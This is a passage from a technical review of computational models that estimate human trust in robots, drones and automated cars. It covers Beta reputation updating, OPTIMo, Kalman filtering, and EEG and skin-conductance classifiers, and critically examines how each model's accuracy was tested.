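Among the Bayesian decision makers, successes had slightly more weight than failures on average. Guo and Yang found the reverse for most of their participants, so this result weakens the case that people generally weigh failures more heavily (negativity bias). For a person with these average values, a failure would still lower trust by 0.33 points out of 100, while a success would raise it by only 0.22. This difference arises entirely because trust starts at 0.64, which leaves it more room to fall than to rise.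 Perhaps people who see a detector fail about one time in three stop treating each failure as remarkable. Some individuals may also show the opposite of the average pattern.

The fitted weights for the oscillators are close to zero. Over 100 trials they would add only about 5 to a starting sum of 7.3, so predicted trust stays near the middle of the scale with a wide spread around it. The model cannot produce swings in trust, so it treats them as noise around a nearly flat line.

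### When the machine changes or the outcome is unclear

Guo and Yang concede that their model assumes the robot's ability stays constant. If that ability changes, predicted trust can adjust too slowly. In the worked example, the supervisor's parameters were 170 and 105 after 100 trials. If the detector then breaks and gives ten wrong reports in a row, predicted trust falls only from 0.62 to 0.52, and few real supervisors would lose so little trust. The same ten failures at the start would have reduced predicted trust from 0.67 to 0.15.

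Jøsang and Ismail had already proposed a way to handle traders whose behaviour changes. Before each update, the system multiplies the old totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, so that old evidence counts for less. If the factor is 0.9 and the supervisor's trust has settled around 0.62, ten failures in a row lower it to about 0.13. But trust never fully stabilizes. Even after thousands of trials with a dependable machine, a single failure would lower it by about 11 points. A modeller has to choose between a model that stabilizes and one that keeps responding to change, and experiments with constant reliability can't show which is better.

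The model also requires each outcome to be a clear success or failure that the person learns of immediately. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation and suggest extending the model to graded or delayed results. The model can also count different kinds of failure as the same. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the 62% reliable detector produced 36 false alarms and 2 missed threats, while the 70% reliable detector produced 20 false alarms and 10 missed threats. The model records 38 failures for the first detector and 30 for the second, although a missed threat may worry a supervisor far more than a false alarm.

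In both drone experiments, Chung and Yang told participants after each trial whether the detector had been right. People who ask an AI assistant for advice often never learn whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. These figures measure reliance, not trust ratings, but they suggest a problem with the model's input. Given the unhelpful assistant's true record, a Beta model would predict falling trust, even though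 users without feedback still found that assistant persuasive. The model would have to count the failures that users notice, and the machine usually has no record of those.

### Updating during a task

A robot arm may take many seconds to carry an object, and a person watching can start to worry long before the arm drops anything. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) therefore updates the two parameters at each of 20 steps within a task.

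The robot needs a running score of its own performance. A person first demonstrates the task by moving the robot's arm by hand. The researchers use these demonstrations to train a neural network that gives every combination of position and movement a reward between −1 and 1, with higher rewards for behaviour closer to the demonstrations. This means nobody has to define good performance by hand. If the reward at a step is above a threshold, α increases by w_s × reward. Otherwise, β increases by w_f × e^|reward|, where e is about 2.718. A discount factor is intended to make older steps count for less. The researchers fit the threshold, the discount factor and the four original parameters together, using ratings the person gives after each task.

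The fitted weights were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, which Dagdanov and colleagues take as agreement with earlier findings of negativity bias. But much of the asymmetry is built into the formula, and failures would weigh more even if the two fitted weights were equal. The reward is never above 1, so a good step can add at most 3.79 to α. The exponential is never below 1, so a bad step must add at least 4.54 to β, and one with a reward of −0.5 adds about 7.5.

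The test had one participant, a 25-year-old man with technical experience of working with robots. He watched the arm carry a tile past an obstacle and rated his trust on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to percentages. They compared the new method with their own version of Guo and Yang's model, which updates only when a task ends:

| Run | Reported trust | Error, updating after the task | Error, updating at every step |
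|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5.61 | 9.31 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 10% | 19.17 | 8.91 |
| 4 | 10% | 18.61 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 10% | 18.17 | 0.18 |

The new method was worse in the first two runs, in which the robot succeeded, and much better in the other three. Five ratings from one person, with only two distinct values, can't show that it would work for anyone else. They also don't test the method's main advantage, which is estimating trust during a run. In the first run, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% halfway through and then climbed to 21%, but the participant gave no rating until the end, so nobody knows whether his trust followed that path. Dagdanov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and also note that the estimate becomes more certain with every step. With 20 updates per task, the estimate can become very certain even when the person has rated their trust only a handful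 of times.

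## How can trust be inferred from what people do?

When a supervisor takes the controls from a robot or a driver switches off an autopilot, the act provides some evidence about trust without anyone having to ask a question. Machines can usually record such acts during the task with equipment they already have.

Interventions are an imperfect measure of trust because people also intervene when they are bored, have time to spare or think they can do the job better themselves. In Gao and Lee's model, for example, a rise in self-confidence can lead to the same switch to manual control as a fall in trust.

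*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, a doctoral thesis by Xu (2016), reports two studies that show the value and limits of inferring trust from behavior. Participants watched a simulated drone steer itself along roads, coastlines and other boundaries, and could take over at any time. In the study with 21 roboticists, the share of time a person spent intervening was strongly related to the trust they reported, while the robot's record of its failures was only marginally related. But when the same people flew the same routes again, their trust ratings changed significantly and their rate of intervention did not. In the other study, the drone sometimes reached a junction where the task called for a different road. Participants knew that it could not switch roads by itself, and their trust went up slightly on average after it failed to do so.

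In some tasks, taking manual control is a sign of high trust rather than low trust. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) simulates a team of robots that plan cautious routes on their own. A robot suggests that the person plan a shorter, riskier route by hand only when the person's estimated trust in it is high enough. An estimator fitted to Xu's drone supervisors would wrongly treat that manual control as a sign of low trust.

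### Filtering with two levels of trust

A single action reveals little about a person's trust, so estimators rely on filtering, for which the simplest model is a hidden Markov model. In lecture notes on graphical models, Laskey (2019) describes this as a model in which the hidden state and the observations both take discrete values, such as "high" and "low", and the state changes randomly between its values.

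In an invented example, a robot's model gives a 0.7 chance that its supervisor's trust is high. The robot then fails. A failure turns high trust into low trust with a chance of 0.3, and low into high with a chance of 0.05 (some people are impressed by how a robot handles a failure). The chance of high trust is now

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.505

The supervisor then intervenes. People with high trust do so 20% of the time in this situation and people with low trust 60% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

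P(high | intervention) = (0.505 × 0.2) / (0.505 × 0.2 + 0.495 × 0.6) = 0.101 / 0.398 = 0.254

If the supervisor had left the robot alone, the same calculation with 0.8 and 0.4 would have given 0.671, nearly back to the estimate before the failure.

Now suppose that 30% of the time the supervisor intervenes for a reason unrelated to trust, and otherwise behaves as before. The probability of an intervention becomes 0.44 under high trust and 0.72 under low trust, and the estimate after an intervention is 0.384. A robot that ignored the other reasons would still arrive at 0.254. It would underestimate trust after every intervention, so more data would not correct the error.

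### OPTIMo

Xu and Gregory Dudek published the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) in 2015. The full model uses interventions, reports of changes in trust and occasional ratings as well as performance, unlike the cut-down version in Guo and Yang's comparison. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, in which arrows link variables that affect each other within a time step or from one step to the next. Each link has a probability formula. The robot's performance affects trust, and trust affects everything the person does or reports. Each step lasts three seconds in the real-time version.

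Trust is a number from 0 to 1. Its expected value at step k is

trust_(k−1) + b + w1 × p_k + w2 × (p_k − p_(k−1))

where p_k is the share of camera frames in which the robot found a boundary to follow. (Xu at one point defines p as the share of failed frames, but the thesis's worked examples treat 1 as good performance.) The constant b is the person's general drift, w1 is the weight on current performance and w2 is the weight on a change in performance. Actual trust varies around the expected value with a standard deviation of 0.005.

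For one participant, Xu's fitted values were b = −0.0089, w1 = 0.0153 and w2 = 0.0029. On a 100-point scale, this person's trust rises by 0.64 points per step while the robot works. It falls by 1.18 points on the first failed step and by 0.89 on each further one, then rises by 0.93 on the first good step after the failure. The weight on change, w2, makes trust react more sharply at the start and end of a failure, but it has no lasting effect because the extra 0.29 points lost on the first failed step are regained on the first good one.

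With these numbers, the model also has a weakness. Rises and falls in expected trust cancel out if the robot finds a boundary in 58% of frames. If it does better than that, expected trust climbs to the top of the scale, and if it does worse, expected trust sinks to the bottom. About four minutes of faultless tracking would raise this person's expected trust from 50 to 100. Only new observations can hold the estimate in between. Dagdanov and colleagues criticise dynamic Bayesian networks for lacking a mathematical account of how trust stabilizes over repeated collaboration, and the criticism is fair for this participant's fitted model.

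The formula for interventions is

P(intervention) = S(c0 + c1 × trust + c2 × change in trust + c3 × external cause)

where S is a function that turns any number into a probability. The external cause is 1 when the task has just switched to a new boundary, so that the supervisor has to steer however much they trust the robot. This is OPTIMo's answer to the ambiguity of interventions, and it works only for causes that the robot can detect. A switch of target is one of them, but boredom is not.

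For the same participant, c0 was 131.2, c1 was −157.1, c2 was −9,887 and c3 was 83.84. If trust is steady at 0.80, the chance of an intervention is 99.6%, but at 0.85 it is only 9%. The chance is even more sensitive to changes in trust, since a fall of 0.01 within one step raises it as much as a level 0.63 lower would. An intervention by this person is therefore mainly evidence that trust has just dropped, and much weaker evidence that it is low. With weights this extreme, small differences in trust can move the chance of an intervention from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, which may be partly because the model was fitted to only five short sessions.

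The person can also press a button to report that trust has been gained, lost or unchanged. The chance of a "gained" report is

β + (1 − 3β) × S(κ × (change in trust − o))

Here o is the size of change in trust at which the person tends to report a change, κ sets how sharply the chance of a report rises around that point, and β allows for pressing the wrong button, which Xu added because participants admitted to hasty presses. The formula for "lost" is the mirror image, and "unchanged" gets the remaining probability. The model treats each occasional trust rating as the true trust level plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

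To estimate trust, a computer divides the trust scale into 300 narrow intervals and stores a probability for each. All intervals start out equally likely, because participants found it hard to rate a robot they had not yet used. At every step, the computer shifts the probabilities according to the robot's performance, multiplies each by how likely the person's latest action or report would be at that level of trust, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the same calculation as the two-level example above, but with 300 levels. The estimate can have two peaks, for instance when the robot keeps failing and an inattentive supervisor keeps reporting that trust has been gained.

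The model uses ten numbers for each operator: three for how performance changes trust, four for interventions and three for the button reports. Xu's procedure for finding them starts with random values and estimates the operator's trust throughout the recorded sessions, using later evidence to revise earlier estimates. It then picks the ten values that best explain this estimated history, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Fitting each person separately makes sense because Xu and Dudek (2016) found, in *Towards Modeling Real-Time Trust in Asymmetric Human–Robot Collaborations*, that users' personalities strongly influenced how their trust responded.

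### How accurate was OPTIMo?

Xu tested the model on 21 roboticists, 20 of them men, at the field trials of a Canadian robotics network in April 2014. Most were graduate students, and on average they had programmed mobile robots for four years. Each completed ten short recorded sessions and rated their trust after every one. The gamepad vibrated to prompt them to report by button every 5 to 10 seconds. Participants earned points for keeping the drone on its route, but only a tenth as fast when they steered it themselves. This rule discouraged people from taking over out of boredom, so interventions were probably clearer evidence of distrust than they would be in ordinary work.

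Xu fitted the model to each person's first five sessions and predicted the ratings in the other five:

| Model | Mean RMSE (trust from 0 to 1) | Participants with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMo, 3-second steps | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, 150-second steps | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| Lee and Moray's equation, fitted to everyone together | 0.14 | not applicable |
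| Running total of button reports | not applicable | 8 of 21 |

When both models were fitted to each person, OPTIMo's error was at most half that of Lee and Moray's equation. But the equation was at a disadvantage because its coefficients had to be estimated from a handful of ratings per person. A single version of the equation for the whole group had an error of 0.14, lower than that of the real-time version of OPTIMo. That version also used an outside measure of how well the drone kept to its route, which a robot in the field would rarely have.

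The correlations measure whether predictions rose and fell with a person's ratings. Each person gave only five test ratings, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to be significant, and the low correlations are not strong evidence against any of the models. A bigger problem for OPTIMo is that simply adding up the button reports did about as well on this measure. OPTIMo also used those reports when it predicted the ratings in the test sessions. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how well interventions would work as evidence of trust without button reports, which a designer usually wouldn't have.

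Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that neither the model nor the experiment accounted for risk. Little was at stake if the simulated drone strayed, but risk is much harder to leave out in a car.

### A Kalman filter for drivers

One of the earlier estimators that Jeevanandam and Jain list, by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), needs no answers from the driver once it is running. It estimates trust from the share of time the driver leaves the automation on, the share of time they look at a second task (gaze is often classed as a bodily signal), and how well they do at that task.

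Eighty people drove a simulated car that kept its lane and speed but could not steer around abandoned vehicles. While the car drove itself, they earned points by finding a letter Q among many Os on another screen. A driver who trusts the car should look at that screen more, use the automation for longer and score higher. Each person made two drives with 12 events each. In each event, the warning system either correctly announced an obstacle, gave a false alarm or missed an obstacle.

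The model of trust is linear, on a scale from 0 to 100:

trust_(k+1) = 0.981 × trust_k + effect of event + noise

A correct warning adds 3.36 to trust, a false alarm subtracts 0.61 and a miss subtracts 1.30. Each observation is proportional to trust, again with noise. For example, the share of time spent looking at the search screen is 0.00687 × trust, so a driver with trust of 70 should look at it 48% of the time.

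A Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating trust in a model like this, where the equations are linear and the noise follows a bell curve. It stores only two numbers, the estimate and its variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. When an observation arrives, the new estimate is a weighted average of the predicted trust and the trust the observation implies, with more weight on the less uncertain of the two.

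Suppose the estimate is 70 with a variance of 4, and the system then gives a correct warning. Predicted trust is 0.981 × 70 + 3.36, or about 72. The variance becomes 0.981² × 4 + 1.24, or about 5.1, where 1.24 is the fitted variance of the noise in trust. The driver then looks at the search screen only 40% of the time, which implies trust of 0.40 / 0.00687, or about 58. With the fitted noise for gaze, this implied value has a variance of about 21. It therefore gets a weight of 5.1 / (5.1 + 21), or about 0.19, and the new estimate is

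72 − 0.19 × (72 − 58) ≈ 69

The correct warning raised the estimate by two points, and the driver's watchfulness then lowered it by nearly three. In the fitted model, use of the automation has about as much weight as gaze, and the search score has about a fifth as much.

The middle half of the gaze measurements ran from 32% to 65%, which by the same arithmetic would imply trust anywhere from 47 to 95. Some of that spread must come from differences in how people habitually divide their attention. An estimator with the same settings for everyone will give a low trust score to a driver who always watches the road, even if that driver trusts the car.

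Azevedo-Sa and colleagues fitted the model to 76 of the drivers and tested it on the other four. The error averaged 12.5 points over their eight drives, but ranged from 2.7 to 20.7. One driver's error was 14.2 on one drive and 2.7 on the other. Four people are too few to say how accurate the estimates would be for a new driver.

The "true" trust in this test was also partly an assumption. During each drive, drivers reported whether each event had changed their trust, on a five-step scale from a significant decrease to a significant increase. They filled in a trust questionnaire after the drive, and the researchers worked backward from it, counting each step as three points. One driver reported less trust after a false alarm, but then used the automation more, looked at the search screen more and scored higher, so the trust estimate went up. The data can't show whether the report was wrong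 or the behaviour had another cause.

### What a takeover says about trust

The car never made a mistake in either of Jeevanandam and Jain's driving experiments, but most people still took over at some point. The researchers' 2025 model attributes most drivers' takeovers to trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one of the 16 drivers, perhaps because they had no second task.

How much a takeover reveals about trust depends on how these causes combine. In the 2025 model, high trust alone is enough to keep the automation on, so a takeover means that trust must be below the driver's threshold. Leaving the automation on reveals much less, because low risk is also enough. In the 2026 experiment, however, Jeevanandam and Jain describe a driver who tended to use the automation only when perceived risk was below 0.3 and trust was above 0.65. For this driver, leaving the automation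 on suggests high trust, while a takeover may only mean that the road looked dangerous. An estimator that assumed the wrong rule would be most confident about trust when the driver's behaviour revealed least about it.

The 2026 estimator therefore learns a rule for each driver. It fits a decision tree to the first part of the drive, which finds the thresholds of trust, risk and workload that best separate automated from manual driving. It then tracks only the states that appear in the tree. If a driver's takeovers depend on risk alone, they contain no information about trust, so the uncertainty about trust would keep growing until the driver next rated their trust.

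Drivers also change. When a driver's behaviour or rating doesn't fit any state the model considers possible, the estimator widens its range and refits the model at the next rating. This happened twice for one driver, first because of a risk rating and then because of ratings of both risk and trust. The estimates were noticeably less precise after the second refit.

The estimator's forecasts of reliance a minute ahead scored 0.82 on average, against 0.76 for the particle filter and 0.68 for the equations without updates. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random moment of automated driving above a random moment of manual driving, so guessing would give 0.5. Updating clearly seems worthwhile, but the estimator's lead over the particle filter is tentative because scores varied widely among the 15 drivers, with standard deviations above 0.2. The estimator could also forecast reliance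 very well for a driver who reacts only to risk, even if its estimates of trust were uninformative.

One remedy is to measure risk separately. According to Jeevanandam and Jain, a 2024 estimator by Hu and colleagues feeds the driver's intervention rate, attention, progress on a second task and self-reported risk into a Kalman filter. This should help to separate takeovers caused by nervousness from those caused by distrust, but it requires asking drivers questions, which behavioural evidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

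Another approach is to combine many signals and use the data to determine which ones matter. Konishi did this in *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, for cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. The model predicts trust from its past values and from behavioural, physiological and road data, and it can represent nonlinear relationships. Participants drove a simulator twice, a week apart, whereas the other driving experiments here each lasted about an hour. Trust changed differently in the two drives, although Konishi's analysis indicates that a single model may be able to capture both. An estimator fitted during someone's first drive could therefore misestimate that person's trust a week later, unless its model accounts for the gap.

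## Can brain activity, skin conductance and gaze reveal trust?

A supervisor may go several minutes without touching the controls, which leaves an estimator that depends on interventions with little data. Bodily signals continue during these gaps, and people have limited control over most of them. Researchers have built models that estimate trust from brain activity, sweat, heartbeat, breathing and eye movements. These models do better than guessing in laboratory tests, but it is harder to show that they detect trust rather than effort or stress.

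### What the sensors record

| Signal | What the sensor records | Why it might vary with trust | How quickly it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages at the scalp from the activity of brain cells | Deciding whether to believe an unreliable machine takes thought and may cause worry | Within a fraction of a second |
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current crosses the skin, which increases with sweating | Doubt and worry can make people sweat | After one to a few seconds |
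| Heart activity (ECG) | The electrical signal of each heartbeat | Stress and effort change the heart's speed and regularity | Speed within seconds; regularity takes longer to measure |
| Near-infrared imaging | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | Busy parts of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood | After several seconds |
| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, pupil size and blinks | People keep an eye on a machine they doubt | Gaze within a fraction of a second; pupils within about a second |

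Response speed matters because a machine has to match each response to its cause. If a drone's detector misses a threat and a door slams two seconds later, the rise in skin conductance that follows could be a response to either event.

Gaze has the most direct connection with trust, since looking at a machine is a way of checking it. People who monitor several drone video feeds look more often and for longer at automation that is frequently wrong. But people may also look more because the task is harder. In *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams*, people looked back at an autonomous teammate more often when the environment was complex, and less often when the teammate was versatile. Counting repeat looks as distrust would therefore underestimate trust in complex environments.

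### From a raw signal to an estimate

Most researchers record a signal, clean it, cut it into short windows, summarize each window in numbers, label the windows, train a classifier and test it. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018) describes these steps in detail. It comes from the group that developed the equations with cumulative trust and expectation bias.

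Forty-eight adults in Indiana played the driver of a car with a sensor that detects obstacles. In each trial, the screen reported either an obstacle or a clear road. The participant chose "trust" or "distrust" and then saw whether that choice was correct. The sensor was always right in reliable trials and right half the time in faulty ones. The analysis covered the first 40 trials, made up of one reliable block and one faulty block. One group started with the reliable block and the other with the faulty one.

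The researchers recorded EEG at nine places on the scalp, 256 times a second, and skin conductance at two fingers, 52 times a second. They used software to remove traces of muscle and eye movements. They then excluded three people with abnormal EEG recordings and, for everyone else, discarded the data from two electrodes near the forehead that picked up blinks.

They cut the remaining signal into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and kept only those between the sensor's report and the participant's response, about 129 per person. For each window they calculated 149 numbers, called features. Of these, 147 came from the EEG, including the strength of fast and slow brain waves and how closely the signals from pairs of electrodes rose and fell together. The other two measured quick changes in skin conductance.

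Akash and colleagues labeled every window from a reliable block as trust and every window from a faulty block as distrust, whatever the participant had chosen in that trial. They justified this with data from 581 people who had done the task online, whose average choices followed the sensor's reliability. But an average can't show that every participant trusted the sensor in every reliable trial.

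Labels can also come from people's own ratings, if those ratings measure trust well, but the timing of a rating can be misleading. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) let 65 people move a trust slider whenever they liked. The timing of their ratings depended mainly on how far the robot had got in its task, and very little on how much they trusted the robot.

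The classifier then learns how the features differ between the two labels. Akash and colleagues used quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits one bell-shaped distribution to the trust windows and another to the distrust windows. As an invented example with a single feature, suppose a skin-conductance score averages 2 in trust windows, with a standard deviation of 1, and 4 in distrust windows, with a standard deviation of 2. A new window has a score of 3. The trust distribution has a density of 0.242 at that point and the distrust distribution 0.176. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

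P(trust) = 0.242 / (0.242 + 0.176) = 0.58

At a score of 5, the same calculation gives only about 0.02. With several features, the method also accounts for how they vary together. Other classifiers draw the boundary differently. *Using Physiological Measures, Gaze, and Facial Expressions to Model Human Trust* (2025) applies six of them to signals recorded while people worked with a robot.

### What the accuracy figures mean

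Akash and colleagues built two kinds of model. For the "general" model, they used data from 33 participants to choose 12 features that worked reasonably well for everyone. For the "customized" model, they chose a separate, shorter list for each person, averaging about four features. The general model classified 71.22% of windows correctly and the customized one 78.55%. An earlier version, in *Real Time Sensing of Trust in Human Machine Interactions* (2016), had reached 71.57% with ten features.

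Individual results varied widely around these averages. The customized model was 100% accurate for at least one person but only 62% accurate for another. It correctly classified 83% of distrust windows and 73% of trust windows. These rates and the overall accuracy imply that more than half the windows came from faulty trials, so always answering "distrust" would have been right perhaps 55% to 60% of the time. The models were more accurate than that, but by a smaller margin than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

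The "general" model shares only its list of features across people. Both models needed a separate classifier for each person, trained on that person's own data. A new driver would therefore first have to use a sensor that worked and then one that failed. The shared list also worked for 12 people whose data had not been used to choose it, with an accuracy of 73.13%, but their classifiers still needed training on their own windows of data.

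The testing method probably inflated the figures. The researchers split each person's windows at random into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth. Neighbouring windows share half a second of signal, so the classifier had often seen part of a test window during training. A test window with a neighbour on each side has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of having at least one of them in the training data. The customized models had a further advantage because the researchers chose features for them using all of the person's windows, including the test windows.

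Signals can also drift over time as an electrode dries or a person gets tired. Because each person completed one block before the other, a personal classifier could do well by distinguishing early windows from late ones. Reversing the order for half the participants does not prevent this, because each classifier learns from only one person. A fairer test would alternate several short reliable and faulty blocks and hold out whole blocks for testing.

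The estimates also respond more slowly than the sensors. To prevent sudden jumps, Akash and colleagues replaced each estimate of the probability of trust with the median of the estimates from 15 successive windows. Each trial had only about three windows, so the smoothed estimate covered nearly five trials.

The useful features differed greatly from person to person. Only 11 of the 149 were useful for four or more of the 45 participants. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* similarly argues that the 2016 version's ten features are unlikely to suit everyone. The laboratory conditions also suited the sensors better than those in a car would. Participants kept their hands still on a desk, in a room between 72 and 74 degrees Fahrenheit, with conductive cream under the electrodes.

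### Distrust, surprise or hard work?

Even perfect accuracy would not show that the classifier detects trust. The experimenters induced distrust by making the sensor fail, which can also surprise or annoy people and makes their next decision harder. A classifier could tell reliable blocks from faulty ones by detecting any of these other effects.

Suppose an engineer warns a supervisor that a drone's detector will be unreliable for ten minutes while the drone flies through fog. The detector then makes mistakes, as expected. The supervisor trusts it no less, but checks every image, works harder and starts to sweat. A classifier trained on reliable and faulty blocks might well classify this response as distrust. Treating failure as a sign of distrust would also have been wrong for Xu's participants, whose trust rose slightly on average after the drone failed in a way they expected.

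Calm can also be mistaken for trust. A supervisor who no longer trusts a detector and ignores it may show as few signs of stress as one who trusts it completely.

In the 2018 experiment, immediate surprise is not the most likely explanation, because the windows ended before participants learned whether they had been right. Effort and lingering frustration are harder to rule out. To explain why their features might track trust, Akash and colleagues cite earlier findings that link activity at the same parts of the scalp to mental workload, difficult problems and anxiety. They also cite research on text chat in which skin conductance varied with both trust and mental load. These findings make it plausible that the features respond to something real, but they support workload as an explanation at least as well as trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the meaning of bodily signals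 depends heavily on the task, so researchers need either tightly controlled conditions or slow manual annotation to interpret them.

Better experiments can separate the explanations. Researchers can change the difficulty of the task independently of the automation's reliability. If the work gets harder but the person's trust does not change, the trust estimate should stay the same. Researchers can also change trust without changing how often the machine fails. According to King's College London, Choo and Nam did something like this in 2022. They varied the automation's reliability and credibility separately in a simulated flight task, and compared trust ratings with the estimates of a neural network trained on EEG. Another option is to ask people about trust and workload separately, then check whether the sensor data still predict trust when workload is equal.

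### Measuring trust and workload together

*Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) combined two of these precautions. Its models used people's actions rather than bodily signals, so they are a useful baseline for judging what sensors add. Fifteen people each completed 12 trials of a simulated spacecraft docking. In each trial, they steered toward a space station for 50 seconds, then had 20 seconds to choose one of two voltages with the help of an automated adviser and a noisy gauge. The adviser was right in nine trials and wrong in three. The difficulty of the steering (easy, medium or hard) varied independently of the adviser's mistakes.

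After each trial, participants filled in separate questionnaires about trust, workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next). Kintz and colleagues paired trust with how long participants took to settle on a voltage, workload with how long they took to respond to a warning light, and situation awareness with the share of changes in fuel and distance that they called out.

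The researchers measured predictions with Q², which compares a model's errors with those from always predicting the average rating:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model has a Q² of 1, and a model that is no more accurate than always guessing the average has a Q² of 0. A negative Q² means the model is less accurate than guessing the average.

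The time people took to choose was a poor guide to trust. Each extra second corresponded to about two points less trust on the questionnaire, but Q² was only 0.07 for new trials and −0.02 for new people. It rose to 0.26 and 0.18 when the model also included information about the task, such as how well the gauge agreed with the adviser. Adding what people had said about themselves beforehand, chiefly their attitude to monitoring automation, raised it to 0.55 and 0.48. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the circumstances and the person's general attitude rather than from how long they took to choose. These figures exclude two participants whose trust ratings hardly varied.

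### Testing on new people

Predicting trust in a new trial is easier when the model was trained on other trials from the same person. People differ in resting heart rate, how much they sweat and how they use a rating scale, and a model can learn these differences without learning anything about trust.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In the training data, Ana's trust ratings average 80 and Ben's average 40. In new trials, Ana gives ratings of 75 and 85, and Ben gives 35 and 45. The squared differences between these four ratings and their average of 60 total 1,700. A model that always predicts 80 for Ana and 40 for Ben has squared errors that total 100, so its Q² is 1 − 100/1,700, or 0.94. Yet the model has no information about why either person's trust changes, and it can't predict a third person's ratings.

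Testing on new people removes this advantage. It also suits a designer who wants a product to work for a customer without first collecting many ratings from that customer. If a device will have only one user and can be trained on that user's data, testing on new sessions from the same person would be more relevant.

*Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (Richardson, Kintz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant recent results, because it used bodily signals and reported both kinds of test. Ten people each supervised the life-support system of a simulated space habitat for 15 trials of 50 to 95 seconds. An automated assistant suggested how to respond to faults, and its suggestions were wrong in four randomly chosen trials. Participants wore sensors for heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements,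 and completed questionnaires about their trust, workload and situation awareness after every trial.

The final models used no background information about the person and only measurements that would be available at the time. They were linear equations that predicted questionnaire scores, so they could give degrees of trust instead of a choice between trust and distrust. The table sets their Q² beside the results from the docking experiment:

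| Experiment | State | Information used | New trials, same people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kintz and colleagues | Trust | Action and task | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Kintz and colleagues | Trust | Action, task and background | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Kintz and colleagues | Situation awareness | Action and task | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Kintz and colleagues | Situation awareness | Action, task and background | 0.63 | 0.23 |
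| Richardson and colleagues | Trust | Bodily signals | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Richardson and colleagues | Workload | Bodily signals | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Richardson and colleagues | Situation awareness | Bodily signals | 0.78 | 0.74 |

Every score is lower for new people than for new trials. In the docking experiment, adding background information improved predictions of situation awareness for new trials from 0.53 to 0.63 but worsened them for new people from 0.51 to 0.23. The model had probably learned facts about 15 particular people that did not hold for anyone else. A researcher who tested only on new trials would have concluded that the background information helped.

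A Q² of 0.58 for predicting the trust of new people is encouraging but probably too high. Richardson and colleagues left each person out in turn when they calculated the equation's weights, but they had already chosen the measurements using everyone's data. They had as many as 460 candidates (20 bodily measurements in up to 23 versions each), even before combining them in pairs, and only 149 trust ratings. Some of the trust model's 25 terms may be there because they happened to fit the people on whom the researchers later tested it.

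Richardson and colleagues checked for this danger by running the same procedure on random numbers. The resulting model appeared to explain 15% of the variation in its own data, compared with 67% for the real trust model. The search alone is therefore unlikely to account for the whole result, but the check does not show how much the score for new people would fall if their data were left out of the search.

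The experiment also only partly separates trust from workload. It uses separate ratings for each, which is better than assuming that every failure produces distrust. However, the assistant's mistakes could have changed both at once, so even if each rating is predicted well, the trust model might still respond to a change in workload.

### More sensors and more ratings

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, collected far more data on each person. Twelve people looked for troop movements in simulated satellite data with the help of an automated system. They came to the laboratory on four days and used a different version of the system each time. The four versions covered every combination of accuracy (67% or 84%) and explanation style (terse or natural language), so the researchers could change how the system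 communicated without changing how often it was right.

The task paused every 45 seconds for a trust rating, which gave 2,304 ratings. Participants wore six kinds of sensor, covering breathing and all five signals in the first table. The researchers left out the movement of the rating slider so that the model could not use it as a clue. They included the trial number to account for boredom or growing familiarity.

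To test the model, Rindfuss and colleagues held out one of the six trials from each session and chose the features using only the other five. They repeated this with ten random selections. The average Q² was 0.64, and the typical error (RMSE) was 13 points on a 100-point scale. This is a cleaner test than the one in the space-habitat experiment because the held-out trials had no influence on the choice of features. But the training data included other trials from the same people, often later ones from the same session, so the model was not forecasting trust. They say future work should test the model on new people.

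The result also can't be attributed to the sensors alone, because the researchers gave the model personality scores, demographic details, button presses and the system's style of explanation as well. A few background answers are enough to tell 12 people apart, and the model could use them to learn each person's usual level of trust, as in the example of Ana and Ben. One possible input was each person's rating, after every trial, of how much they had relied on the system. A model meant to replace questions should not need that rating.

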